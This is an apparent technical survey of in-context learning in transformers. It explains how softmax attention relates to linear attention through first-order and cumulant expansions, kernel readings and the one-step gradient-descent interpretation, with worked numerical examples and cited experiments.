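# Linear-attention approximations of in-context learning

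## In-context learning, support sets and attention

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its input, without any change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the term into wide use with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen datasets. In their few-shot setting, the prompt held K solved examples followed by one unsolved case. K was usually between 10 and 100, which was as many as would fit in GPT-3's input window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the weights stay fixed, the model has to compute whatever it gains from the examples while it processes the prompt.

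Labelling sentences is one of the simplest cases. The prompt below follows the layout that Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used to study three language models of three to four billion parameters, though the sentences here are new:

```
The bread rose in a warm kitchen -> foo
a dull and overlong sequel -> bar
the funniest play of the year -> bar
Rice boiled over on the back burner -> foo
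She peeled the carrots for the stew ->
```

The right continuation is "foo", because "foo" follows the sentences about cooking and "bar" follows the reviews. A model's training data may well include both kinds of sentence, but the labels are arbitrary and their pairing with these kinds cannot have been in that data, so the model has to get it from the prompt.

The four labelled lines are the *support set*. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, used that term for the handful of labelled pairs from which an image classifier had to learn new classes. The last line, without a label, is the *query*. For each candidate label the model computes a *label score*, a raw number that language-model researchers call a logit. A final normalisation then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The *margin*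 is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other. If each label is a single token, the total cancels and the margin is just a difference of label scores:

$$\log p(\text{foo}) - \log p(\text{bar}) = s_{\text{foo}} - s_{\text{bar}}.$$

Gao and Gao subtract the wrong label's log-probability from the right label's, so a positive margin means a correct preference. They measure the margin in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

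### One attention head

GPT-3 and the models that Gao and Gao studied are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a *residual stream*, a running sum of the token's initial vector and each layer's output. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream at the last position into label scores.

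Each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and a set of attention heads. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that operates on every position separately and identically (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), so it can't move information between positions. The attention heads, which work in parallel, do this instead. In a language model, they move information only from earlier positions to later ones.

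A head works as follows. Write $h_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, and $h_q$ for the stream at the position where the model must give its answer. The head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and with them it computes a query vector $q = W_Q h_q$ and, for each position, a key vector $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V h_j$. (Every position gets a query vector of its own, so the term should not be confused with the query, the unlabelled input.) The *attention score* of position $j$ is the product of query vector and key vector,

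$$s_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this form of attention. Products of long vectors tend to be large, and a softmax with large inputs has gradients close to zero, which slows training.

The softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and passes the result through an output matrix $W_O$ into the residual stream:

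$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Suppose three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the first score rises, from 2 to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third positions each lose more than half their weight, although their scores have not changed.

Substituting the definitions of $q$ and $k_j$ gives $s_j = h_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. This expression is *bilinear* in the stream vectors $h_q$ and $h_j$, so doubling either one doubles the score. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head copies from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies.

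Every head and every MLP adds its output to the same stream, so a label score always splits into contributions from the heads and MLPs. Gao and Gao checked this on each of their prompts and recovered the model's own score for the answer to within 0.05 nats. Each of these contributions may depend on all the examples at once, so the architecture does not determine whether the score also splits into contributions from individual examples.

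### The laboratory version of the task

Sentences are hard to analyze mathematically, so much of the theory uses a numerical task instead. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) drew a new random vector $w$ of 20 numbers for each prompt, drew random inputs $x_i$, and computed the labels as $y_i = w^\top x_i$. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch to take these pairs and a query $x_q$ and output $w^\top x_q$. With 40 examples, the model's error was below 0.001. Memorizing the vectors used in training would not explain this accuracy, because the best of those 32 million vectors would have given an error of about 0.2.

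von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, simplified the input further. In most of their experiments one token holds both an input and its label. The query's token has a zero where the label would go:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_n & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is a token, and the model's prediction appears in the slot that held the zero. This joined-token format has become common. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses it with class labels, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses it with regression.

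When $x$ and $y$ share a column, one head can do the whole computation. It can form its key from the $x$ part and its value from the $y$ part, then write the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i y_i$ into the empty slot. One head can't do this with a text prompt, because the input and label are in separate tokens. In the cooking example, the sentence takes up several tokens, followed by an arrow and then the label as its own token. The prompts in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) are similar, with a tab between input and label and a line break between examples. A head that copies from the label's position finds the label there, but the label token itself contains no information about the sentence that the query should resemble, so an earlier layer has to combine the two.

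There is decent evidence that transformers learn to merge each input with its label. von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only model on alternating input and label tokens, and it reached the same loss as a single layer does on joined tokens. Shortly before its performance jumped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token but not on the rest, which they took as a sign that the layer was merging pairs. Training took about ten times as long, and it failed altogether unless the first layer kept its softmax. For transformers without any softmax, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a solution in which one layer joins each pair and the remaining layers do the regression. The derivation concerns certain critical points of the training loss, so it shows that such a solution exists but not how often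 training reaches it.

Results in the joined format therefore describe what happens after each input is merged with its label, assuming the merging was clean. This is a strong assumption for real sentences, because a language model has to compress a whole sentence into a representation that fits beside the label, and that representation need not resemble the complete vector $x_i$ that the laboratory task supplies.

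### Is the score a sum over the examples?

In principle a model's score could depend on the support set in any way at all. Take twelve examples in a fixed order. They have 4,096 subsets, and a sufficiently irregular model could give the same query an unrelated score for each. The twelve examples also have about 479 million orderings. The *linear reading* is the claim that all this reduces to one simple term per example:

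$$s(x_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, x_i^\top M \, x_q.$$

With two classes, $y_i$ is $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, and $s$ is the margin. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_q$ can be the raw inputs or some internal representation of them. The matrix $M$ is learned during training and stays the same across prompts. Each example therefore contributes its label to $s$, weighted by its bilinear similarity to the query, and this weight does not depend on the other examples.

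The idea of a vote predates in-context learning. The image classifier of Vinyals and colleagues computed its output as $\sum_i a(x_q, x_i)\, y_i$, where $a$ was a softmax over cosine similarities, so the weights summed to one. A *kernel reading* of a transformer claims that it computes a vote of this form, with a normalised, nonlinear similarity in place of the bilinear one. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) found a looser kind of additivity. It fitted linear models to predict a language model's performance from which examples were in the prompt. Across tasks, their predictions for unseen subsets of examples correlated strongly with actual performance. This result is encouraging for the linear reading but does not test it, because each example had a freely fitted coefficient for its average usefulness, which did not depend on its similarity to any particular query.

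If the score were such a sum, interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, could read each example's influence from its term. Without a formula, they have to delete each example in turn and run the model again, which takes $n$ further runs for $n$ examples. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids these reruns for tabular foundation models, transformers that label the rows of a table from other rows whose labels they receive in context. It fits a linear regression to the model's internal vectors after a single run and uses that regression to compute the influence of every row in support sets of up to 4,096 rows.

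To test the method, they corrupted a fifth of the labels and ranked the rows by influence. On the model TabICLv2, the ranking separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking the rows by actual deletion scored 0.80. The regression detected bad labels well but approximated the model only roughly, since the rank correlation between the two sets of influences was 0.67. Its success also does not establish the linear reading, because in a fitted regression every example affects the weight of every other.

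Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that a simple rule is also useful for predicting failures. If a model behaves like a weighted vote among rows, then flipping the labels of the rows with the largest weights should ruin its answers, which can be tested. They describe such rules as summaries of input and output, and do not claim that the network computes them internally. Their standard is still fairly demanding. A rule's probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or better, its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and the two must usually choose the same class. The rule must also still hold under a causal intervention that keeps only the components it names. (A causal intervention changes an internal activation, or removes a component, and measures the effect on the output.) Elhage and colleagues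 had a broader aim in analysing transformers. Developers and users keep finding unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in models years after training, and understanding the computation might help explain or anticipate such behaviour.

The linear reading can be false. Garg and colleagues included a version of it among their baselines, which averages the products $y_i x_i$ and multiplies the result with the query. This amounts to setting $M$ to the identity matrix divided by $n$. Their trained transformer did far better. Even the best fixed $M$ for their task leaves an expected error of $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, about 0.34 with $n = 40$ examples in $d = 20$ dimensions, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. The transformer's error was 0.0006, close to that of least squares. Least squares is also a sum over labels, but the matrix in place of $M$ contains the inverse of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$,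 so each new example changes the weight of all the old ones.

The order of the examples is another difficulty, since a plain sum is the same in any order. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues, who changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points just by rearranging the examples. The effect was smaller in the text-classification and regression tasks of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), where the spread across orderings was about 11% of the mean loss. Gao and Gao found that shuffling twelve examples left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts, which may reconcile the two results. An order-free sum could therefore describe a model well on average and still be badly wrong about individual prompts.

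Even a single head with joined tokens and no sensitivity to order does not compute the plain sum. Its output is a weighted sum of values, but the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. In the three-position example, raising one score halved the other two weights.

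## How softmax attention is turned into a linear form, and what that form predicts

When the attention scores are close to zero, each attention weight is nearly a linear function of all the scores, and so is the head's output.

### The first-order expansion

Suppose a head attends to $n$ examples with attention scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Near zero the exponential $e^s$ is close to $1+s$, so

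$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \approx \frac{1+s_i}{n(1+\bar s)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,(1+s_i-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of the scores. The last step replaces $1/(1+\bar s)$ with $1-\bar s$ and drops products of two scores, which are much smaller than the scores themselves. Each example starts with an equal share, $1/n$, then gains weight if its score is above average and loses weight if it is below. The approximate weights still sum to one, because deviations from a mean cancel.

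Averaging the values with these weights gives the *first-order expansion* of the head's output:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i \approx \bar v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(v_i-\bar v).$$

The *mean term* $\bar v$ is the plain average of the values and is the same for every query. The rest is the covariance between scores and values over the support set, so the query affects the output only through this covariance. If the values are labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the covariance is positive when the positive examples score higher on average than the negative ones.

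In the joined-token format, the key can come from $x_i$ and the value can be $y_i$. Write $B$ for $W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that $s_i = x_i^\top B x_q$. The expansion becomes

$$\bar y + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top B\,x_q.$$

This is the linear reading with $M = B/n$, except for the constant $\bar y$ and the centring, which subtracts the average input $\bar x$ from every input.

*Linear attention* has neither the constant nor the centring. It uses the raw scores as weights, and its simplest version outputs $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i v_i$. Subtracting this from the first-order expansion leaves exactly $\bar v(1-\bar s)$. The two forms therefore agree if the values average to zero, as they do when a support set has equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ labels. Centring the inputs is not enough, since $\bar s = 0$ still leaves the whole mean term. With nine positive labels and three negative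 ones, the mean term adds 0.5 to the output for every query, and linear attention has nothing to match it. (A model with several heads can get rid of the mean term in another way, and softmax heads trained on regression do so in pairs with opposite signs.)

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, derive the same expansion and show that a softmax layer can approximate linear attention if its key-query matrix is multiplied by a small factor $\varepsilon$ and its value matrix by $1/\varepsilon$. The neglected higher-order terms then shrink with $\varepsilon$, but the mean term grows as $1/\varepsilon$. If the $n$ examples are random draws with mean zero, their average has size about $1/\sqrt n$. The approximation therefore requires a small $\varepsilon$ and a large $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is possible only with many examples.

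A softmax layer learned roughly this solution in one of their experiments. Each prompt contained 500 vectors from a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space, plus one noisy vector that the layer had to clean up. The best estimate projects the noisy vector onto the subspace and shrinks it, and linear attention can compute this from enough examples. The softmax layer performed about as well as a linear one. Its key-query matrix was 0.34 times the size of the linear layer's, and its value matrix was about 1/0.34 times the size. On a second task, where the vectors came from eight clusters, the trained key-query scale was 5.1, compared with 0.19 on the subspace task. Whether a softmax layer learns the small-score solution therefore depends on the task.

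### A worked example

Suppose a head sees four one-dimensional inputs, $1$, $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-1$, with labels $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. The query is $x_q = 0.4$, and the head's scores are $s_i = \beta x_i x_q$, where $\beta$ is a scale that training would set. The inputs and labels both average to zero, so the first-order expansion is the same as linear attention.

| Scale $\beta$ | Largest score | Softmax output | Linear form |
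|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.905 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.995 | 3.000 |

At scale 0.5 the softmax weights are 0.302, 0.273, 0.223 and 0.202, and the approximate weights are 0.300, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.200. At scale 10 the first example gets a softmax weight of 0.879 and the second gets 0.119, which leaves almost nothing for the other two. The approximate weights are 1.25, 0.75, $-0.25$ and $-0.75$. They still sum to one, but they can't be interpreted as shares of attention because two are negative and one is greater than one.

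This support set is symmetric enough that the softmax output has an exact formula, $\tanh(0.3\beta)$. It is close to the linear form, $0.3\beta$, when $\beta$ is near zero, and levels off at 1 as $\beta$ grows. Both outputs are positive at every scale, so they always predict the same class, and a proper test of the approximation has to compare the scores themselves.

### The exact output as a series

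The expansion can continue beyond first order, and the further terms have a statistical meaning. Shyam, Pilault and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Attention*, noticed that the exact output of a softmax head is a derivative. Define

$$F(\zeta) = \log \sum_i \exp(s_i + \zeta^\top v_i).$$

The gradient of $F$ at $\zeta = 0$ is $\sum_i a_i v_i$. This fact has been used to spread attention over many processors, but it also connects attention to *cumulants*, which are the derivatives at zero of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. If we pick one of the $n$ examples at random, its score and its value are random quantities. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the joint cumulant of two quantities is their covariance, and the joint cumulant of three is the average product of their deviations from their means.

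To get the series, multiply every score by a number $t$, expand the output in powers of $t$, and set $t = 1$. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proves the step this needs, in a study of players who choose moves by a softmax over past losses. Each derivative of a softmax average is a joint cumulant. For an attention head with scalar values this gives

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = \bar v + \mathrm{Cov}(v,s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa(v,s,s) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\kappa(v,s,s,s) + \cdots$$

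The mean term and the covariance are the first-order expansion again. The next term is the leading error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa(v,s,s) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)(s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

It is large when examples with very high or very low scores tend to have different values from those with middling scores. Suppose the worked example is relabelled so that the outer inputs, $1$ and $-1$, have the label $+1$ and the inner ones, $0.5$ and $-0.5$, have the label $-1$. The covariance is then zero for every query, because each input has the same label as its negative but the opposite score, so the linear form outputs zero at every scale. The softmax output is 0.0074 at scale 0.5, where the second-order term gives 0.0075, and it rises to 0.76 at scale 10.

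With the original labels, the second-order term is zero by symmetry, and the first correction comes from $\kappa(v,s,s,s)$. At scale 0.5 the correction is $-0.0011$, which brings the linear form's 0.150 down to the softmax's 0.149. At scale 10 it is $-9$, which changes the estimate from 3 to $-6$. Adding more terms does not help at that scale, because the series for this support set converges only up to a scale of about 5.2.

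The Taylor series is guaranteed to converge when the scores are close enough to their mean. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* bounds a joint cumulant containing $r$ scores by $r!$ times a power of their spread. This $r!$ cancels the one in the Taylor series, so the terms shrink geometrically when the spread is small. The paper's constants guarantee this if every score lies within about 0.18 of the mean, which is far stricter than the worked example requires.

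The series also shows that softmax attention depends on the spread of the scores, not their overall level. Ten scores of 50 give ten equal weights, just as ten scores of zero do. Adding a constant to every score leaves the covariance and all later cumulants unchanged, which is why the scores appear in centred form. In linear attention, by contrast, adding $c$ to every score changes the output by $c\bar v$.

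The spread of the scores also controls a worst-case bound on the error. *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (2026) compares the logarithm of the softmax denominator with its first-order estimate. The gap is exactly half the variance of the scores, taken under weights somewhere between equal weights and the actual softmax weights. By the same argument, if the values span a range $R$ and the scores a range $\Delta$, the first-order expansion of the output is off by at most $R\Delta^2/8$. For the worked example at scale 0.5, the bound is 0.04, about 36 times the true error. At scale 10 it is 16, which is useless for labels of $\pm 1$.

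Engineers already use expansions of this kind to save computation. *COBS* (2026) uses the average and covariance of the keys in a block to estimate how much attention the block would receive, and so to select which blocks of a long prompt to process. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) expands the log-denominator around a query vector of zero, where every key has equal weight, and finds the same two quantities. This is equivalent to expanding around zero scores, since the scores are linear in the query vector.

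#### Jointly Gaussian data

If scores and values are jointly Gaussian, every joint cumulant beyond the covariance is zero, so the first-order expansion is exact however large the scores are. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, prove this directly. Multiplying a Gaussian density with covariance $\Sigma$ by $e^{a^\top z}$ and normalizing shifts its mean by $\Sigma a$ and leaves its covariance unchanged. Softmax applies this same reweighting, with $a$ linear in the query, so the shift is also linear in the query. A finite support set is never exactly Gaussian, so the result describes the limit of very long prompts and does not establish how quickly real prompts approach it.

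In this limit, a single layer of softmax attention gains nothing over a layer of linear attention except a constant. Barnfield and colleagues studied a task with two kinds of input, such as an image and a text annotation, which share a hidden factor with the label. The strength of that factor varies between prompts. They proved that no single layer of linear attention finds the best predictor for this task, even with unlimited examples. The proof extends to a single softmax layer because its output has the same limiting form.

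Gaussian data may also explain more of the denoising result than small scores do. With Smart and colleagues' reported settings, the scores of their trained softmax layer have a standard deviation of about 1.3 for a typical query, which is too large for the first-order expansion to be accurate on arbitrary data. The covariance formula still held because the vectors in that task were Gaussian. Labels of $\pm 1$ cannot be Gaussian, so the Gaussian argument does not automatically carry over to classification.

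### Three operations called linear

Researchers call an attention head "linear" after any of three different operations: deleting the softmax, expanding it around zero scores, or keeping it and freezing the weights it produces.

Removing the softmax creates a different model that has to be trained. The original motive was speed. With raw scores as weights, a head's output is the query vector multiplied by $\sum_i k_i v_i^\top$, and a program can update this sum one token at a time. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the length of the text, rather than quadratically as in softmax attention. In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) write the softmax numerator as a sum over all powers of the product of query and key. Linear attention keeps only the first-power term, omitting the constant and all higher powers.

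They treated the denominator separately. In language models of about 300 million parameters, they replaced it with the length of the numerator vector, and the training loss precisely followed that of ordinary softmax attention. Replacing it with a learned gate gave slightly worse results and made training less stable. The exact normalisation therefore seems to matter less for language modelling than some control over the size of the output. This mildly supports the linear reading, because the denominator is the source of its clearest conflict with softmax.

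Deleting the softmax does not by itself produce the linear reading, however. In the joined-token format a key and a value can each draw on both the input and the label. As Barnfield and colleagues work out, the general output of one linear-attention layer for long prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u^\top x_i + c\,y_i)\,(x_i^\top A + y_i b^\top)\,x_q,$$

where $u$ and $c$ determine what the value contains, and $A$ and $b$ what the key contains. Multiplying out gives four terms for each example. The two that contain $y_i$ once have the form of the linear reading, with $M = (cA + ub^\top)/n$. The other two contain no label or a squared label, and with labels of $\pm 1$ the square is always 1. They disappear if keys use only inputs and values use only labels. Stacking layers breaks the linear reading too, because the first layer mixes the examples and the second then multiplies these mixtures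 together.

Expanding the softmax approximates the trained model without changing it. The approximation keeps the mean term and the centring, and its accuracy depends on the attention scores the model produces. Applying it to a language model therefore requires measuring either those scores or the error directly.

If the attention weights $a_i$ are frozen, the head's output $W_O\sum_i a_i W_V h_i$ is exactly linear in the vectors $h_i$ that it copies. Elhage and colleagues use this to expand a small attention-only transformer into a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores. This gives each position's exact contribution on one particular prompt, but it doesn't explain the weights, which still come from a softmax over all the attention scores.

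In the worked example at scale 10, the frozen account mispredicts the effect of deleting an example. The first example contributes 0.879 to an output of 0.995, so the account predicts that deleting it would leave 0.116. Deleting it and rerunning the head gives 0.959, because the second example, which had a weight of 0.119, then receives nearly all the attention and has the same label. An exact decomposition of one output is therefore no evidence that the examples contribute independently.

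### Two readings and their predictions

The linear reading assumes one matrix $M$ for all prompts, but if the model divides its sum over the examples by $n$, the matrix is the same only for prompts of the same length. The kernel reading puts a similarity function $K$, which is never negative, in place of the bilinear product $x_i^\top M x_q$ and divides by the total:

$$s(x_q) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i,x_q)}{\sum_j K(x_j,x_q)}.$$

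A single softmax head with joined tokens fits the kernel reading exactly if its keys use only the inputs and its values use only the labels. Its kernel is $K(x_i,x_q)=\exp(x_i^\top B x_q)$. *A Primal-Dual Framework for Transformers and Neural Networks* (2024) writes this kernel as a dot product between infinite lists of features, which contain products of the input's coordinates of every degree. The bilinear similarity uses only the degree-one features. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) describes softmax attention as a standard statistical estimator of the average value among examples whose keys match the query. The linear reading instead computes how labels vary with inputs over the whole support set.

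The linear reading makes six predictions that an experimenter can test, and a single softmax head shares only some of them.

| Prediction of the linear reading | Does one softmax head share it? |
|---|---|
| Examples contribute additively | No |
| The order of the examples does not matter | Yes, without position information or masking |
| Flipping a label flips that example's contribution | Yes, if labels affect only the values |
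| The score grows without bound as the query is scaled up | No |
| A sum over examples grows with $n$, while an average settles | It behaves like the average |
| No query can select one cluster and ignore the rest, if there are more clusters than input dimensions | No, with large scores it can |

Reordering the examples or flipping their labels cannot distinguish the two readings, because both predict the same result in each test. A result that contradicts either prediction would count against both readings. Boursier and Boyer (2026) note in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* that attention ignores token order when it has neither positional encodings, which mark each token's position, nor masking, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Language models have both, so an effect of order shows that position influences the computation, but not that the similarity is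 nonlinear.

Label flips are more informative about where a model uses the labels. If the labels affect only the values, a flip leaves every weight unchanged and reverses the sign of that example's term, in both the softmax and linear forms. If the labels also affect the keys, a flip changes the example's score, and the softmax then changes all the other weights. In a real language model, later tokens also attend to the label token, so a flip could change the representations of later examples too.

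Additivity separates the readings more sharply. For a plain sum, the effect of deleting two examples together equals the sum of their separate effects. A softmax head violates this when the deleted examples compete for attention, as the first two did above. Even the first-order expansion is not strictly additive, since every example affects $\bar s$ and the factor $1/n$. The expansion's departures from additivity are small and regular for long support sets, so a test needs a tolerance as well as a yes-or-no criterion.

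An *attention sink* is a position, usually the first token, that receives the attention weight a head does not place on other tokens. It can make the head behave almost like an unnormalised sum over the examples, even though the softmax is intact. Suppose the worked example at scale 0.5 also has a sink with score 5 and a value of zero. The sink supplies most of the denominator, so the denominator barely changes when examples are added or removed. Including every example twice then nearly doubles the output, from 0.0040 to 0.0077. Without the sink, the output would stay at 0.149.

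The same duplication tests the fifth prediction. An undivided sum doubles when every example appears twice, while an average and a softmax over the examples stay the same. With fresh examples instead of copies, the average fluctuates at first and then settles. If a model's margin keeps growing steadily as the prompt gets longer, an undivided sum, a sink or a later layer that counts examples could explain it, but a single softmax vote over the examples could not.

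Scaling the query separates the readings because a linear score doubles when the query doubles, while the output of a softmax head stays within the range of its values. For labels of $\pm 1$, that range is between $-1$ and $1$. Boursier and Boyer use this limit on the output to control their error bounds. Smart and colleagues show that as the scores grow, all the weight goes to the example with the highest score, if there is only one. Most transformers normalise the length of the vectors that enter each layer, so doubling the input may not change the scores. An experimenter therefore has to scale the query vector after the normalisation, or use a model without it.

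The prediction about clusters follows from what the linear form can express at any scale. Suppose the examples form $K$ tight clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ in $d$ dimensions. For each query to use only the examples in its own cluster, the similarity $c_j^\top M c_k$ must be 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix of similarities must then be the identity, which has rank $K$, but its rank is at most $d$, so no choice of $M$ works when $K > d$. A suitable $M$ can exist when $K \le d$, for instance if the centres are orthogonal, so a test on well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space may find selection without refuting the linear reading. A softmax head does not have this limit. If the centres have equal length and $B$ is a multiple of the identity, every query at a centre has its highest scores in its own cluster, and a large enough multiple gives that cluster nearly all the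 weight.

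## One linear attention head trained on linear regression

The linear reading is exact for a single linear attention head trained on linear regression. The head's output also equals the prediction of one step of gradient descent. This equality led to the *gradient-descent reading*, the claim that a transformer's forward pass computes the same prediction as one or more gradient steps on the support set.

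### Attention as a gradient step

Suppose we fit a linear model $w^\top x$ to the $n$ examples by reducing its squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Gradient descent subtracts $\eta\nabla L$ from the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $w = 0$ the model predicts zero for everything, so one step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

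$$w_1^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top x_q,$$

which is the linear reading with $M = \frac{\eta}{n}I$.

Von Oswald and colleagues gave weights with which a linear head computes this sum on joined tokens. Apart from a sign, and with the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ left out, they are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I.$$

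The key and query matrices zero out the label, so the attention score is $x_i^\top x_q$, and the value matrix keeps only $y_i$. The query token adds nothing to the attention sum because its label slot holds zero.

In the worked example from the previous section (inputs $\pm 1$ and $\pm 0.5$, each with its sign as its label, and the query 0.4), one step predicts $0.3\eta$, the same linear form as before with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. With $\eta = 0.5$ this is 0.15. Least squares divides the sum of $y_i x_i$ by the sum of the squared inputs, which gives $w = 3/2.5 = 1.2$ and a prediction of 0.48. In one dimension, one step can match least squares with a better learning rate, here $\eta = 1.6$.

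In several dimensions there may be no such rate. If the labels are $y_i = w^\top x_i$, one step produces $w_1 = \eta S w$, where $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Suppose $S$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1. A rate of 1 recovers the first coefficient but only a tenth of the second, and a rate of 10 recovers the second but makes the first ten times too large. A *preconditioner*, a matrix that rescales directions of the input before a gradient step, solves the problem if it equals $S^{-1}$. Least squares computes this inverse for each prompt. A trained head has one fixed matrix, so it can suit the typical $S$ of its training prompts but cannot adapt to the $S$ of a new prompt.

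The equality with gradient descent is weaker evidence than it may appear. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, a single layer's output can also be described as an unnormalised vote, in which each example's label is weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. Gradient descent is iterative because each step uses the errors of the previous estimate, and a single step from zero has no previous estimate to use. Telling the two descriptions apart requires models with more layers.

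### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear heads on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They sampled the inputs uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, drew a new $w$ from a normal distribution for each prompt, and added no noise to the labels. For comparison they ran one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate chosen by a search over 10,000 tasks.

The comparison between the trained head and gradient descent used three measures on 10,000 new tasks. The first was the distance between their predictions. Both predictions are linear in the query, so their derivatives with respect to the query are the weight vectors that the two methods implicitly use. The other two measures were the cosine similarity of these vectors and the distance between them. The head and gradient descent had the same loss, and their weight vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

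Different computations can give similar outputs, so the researchers also examined the head's weights. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ affect the output, and doubling one while halving the other leaves it unchanged. Once the researchers corrected for this scaling, the trained products matched the constructed ones. A head with products halfway between the trained and constructed ones had the same loss as either original head.

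The researchers then tested the head outside its training conditions. With larger inputs, larger $w$, or inputs from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions, the head and gradient descent made nearly the same errors. When the researchers applied the head's update repeatedly, it diverged, as did gradient descent. With the updates scaled to 0.75 of their size, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps. The head therefore matches gradient descent even in conditions where training did not require it to. Together with the weights, these tests are convincing evidence that a single trained layer implements gradient descent.

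*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, which process a prompt one token at a time, learn the same algorithm on this task, so the solution is not unique to attention.

In some of von Oswald and colleagues' runs, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, 2025) explains how such drops can arise when the key and query matrices are separate. Training then passes near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Along the way, the model performs principal component regression, which fits the labels using only the directions in which the inputs vary most, and it uses more of these directions as training proceeds.

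### The best single layer

Three papers from 2023 proved that the solution is optimal. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) showed that every global minimum of the training loss makes the head compute the one-step sum when the inputs are standard Gaussian, even if the labels are noisy.

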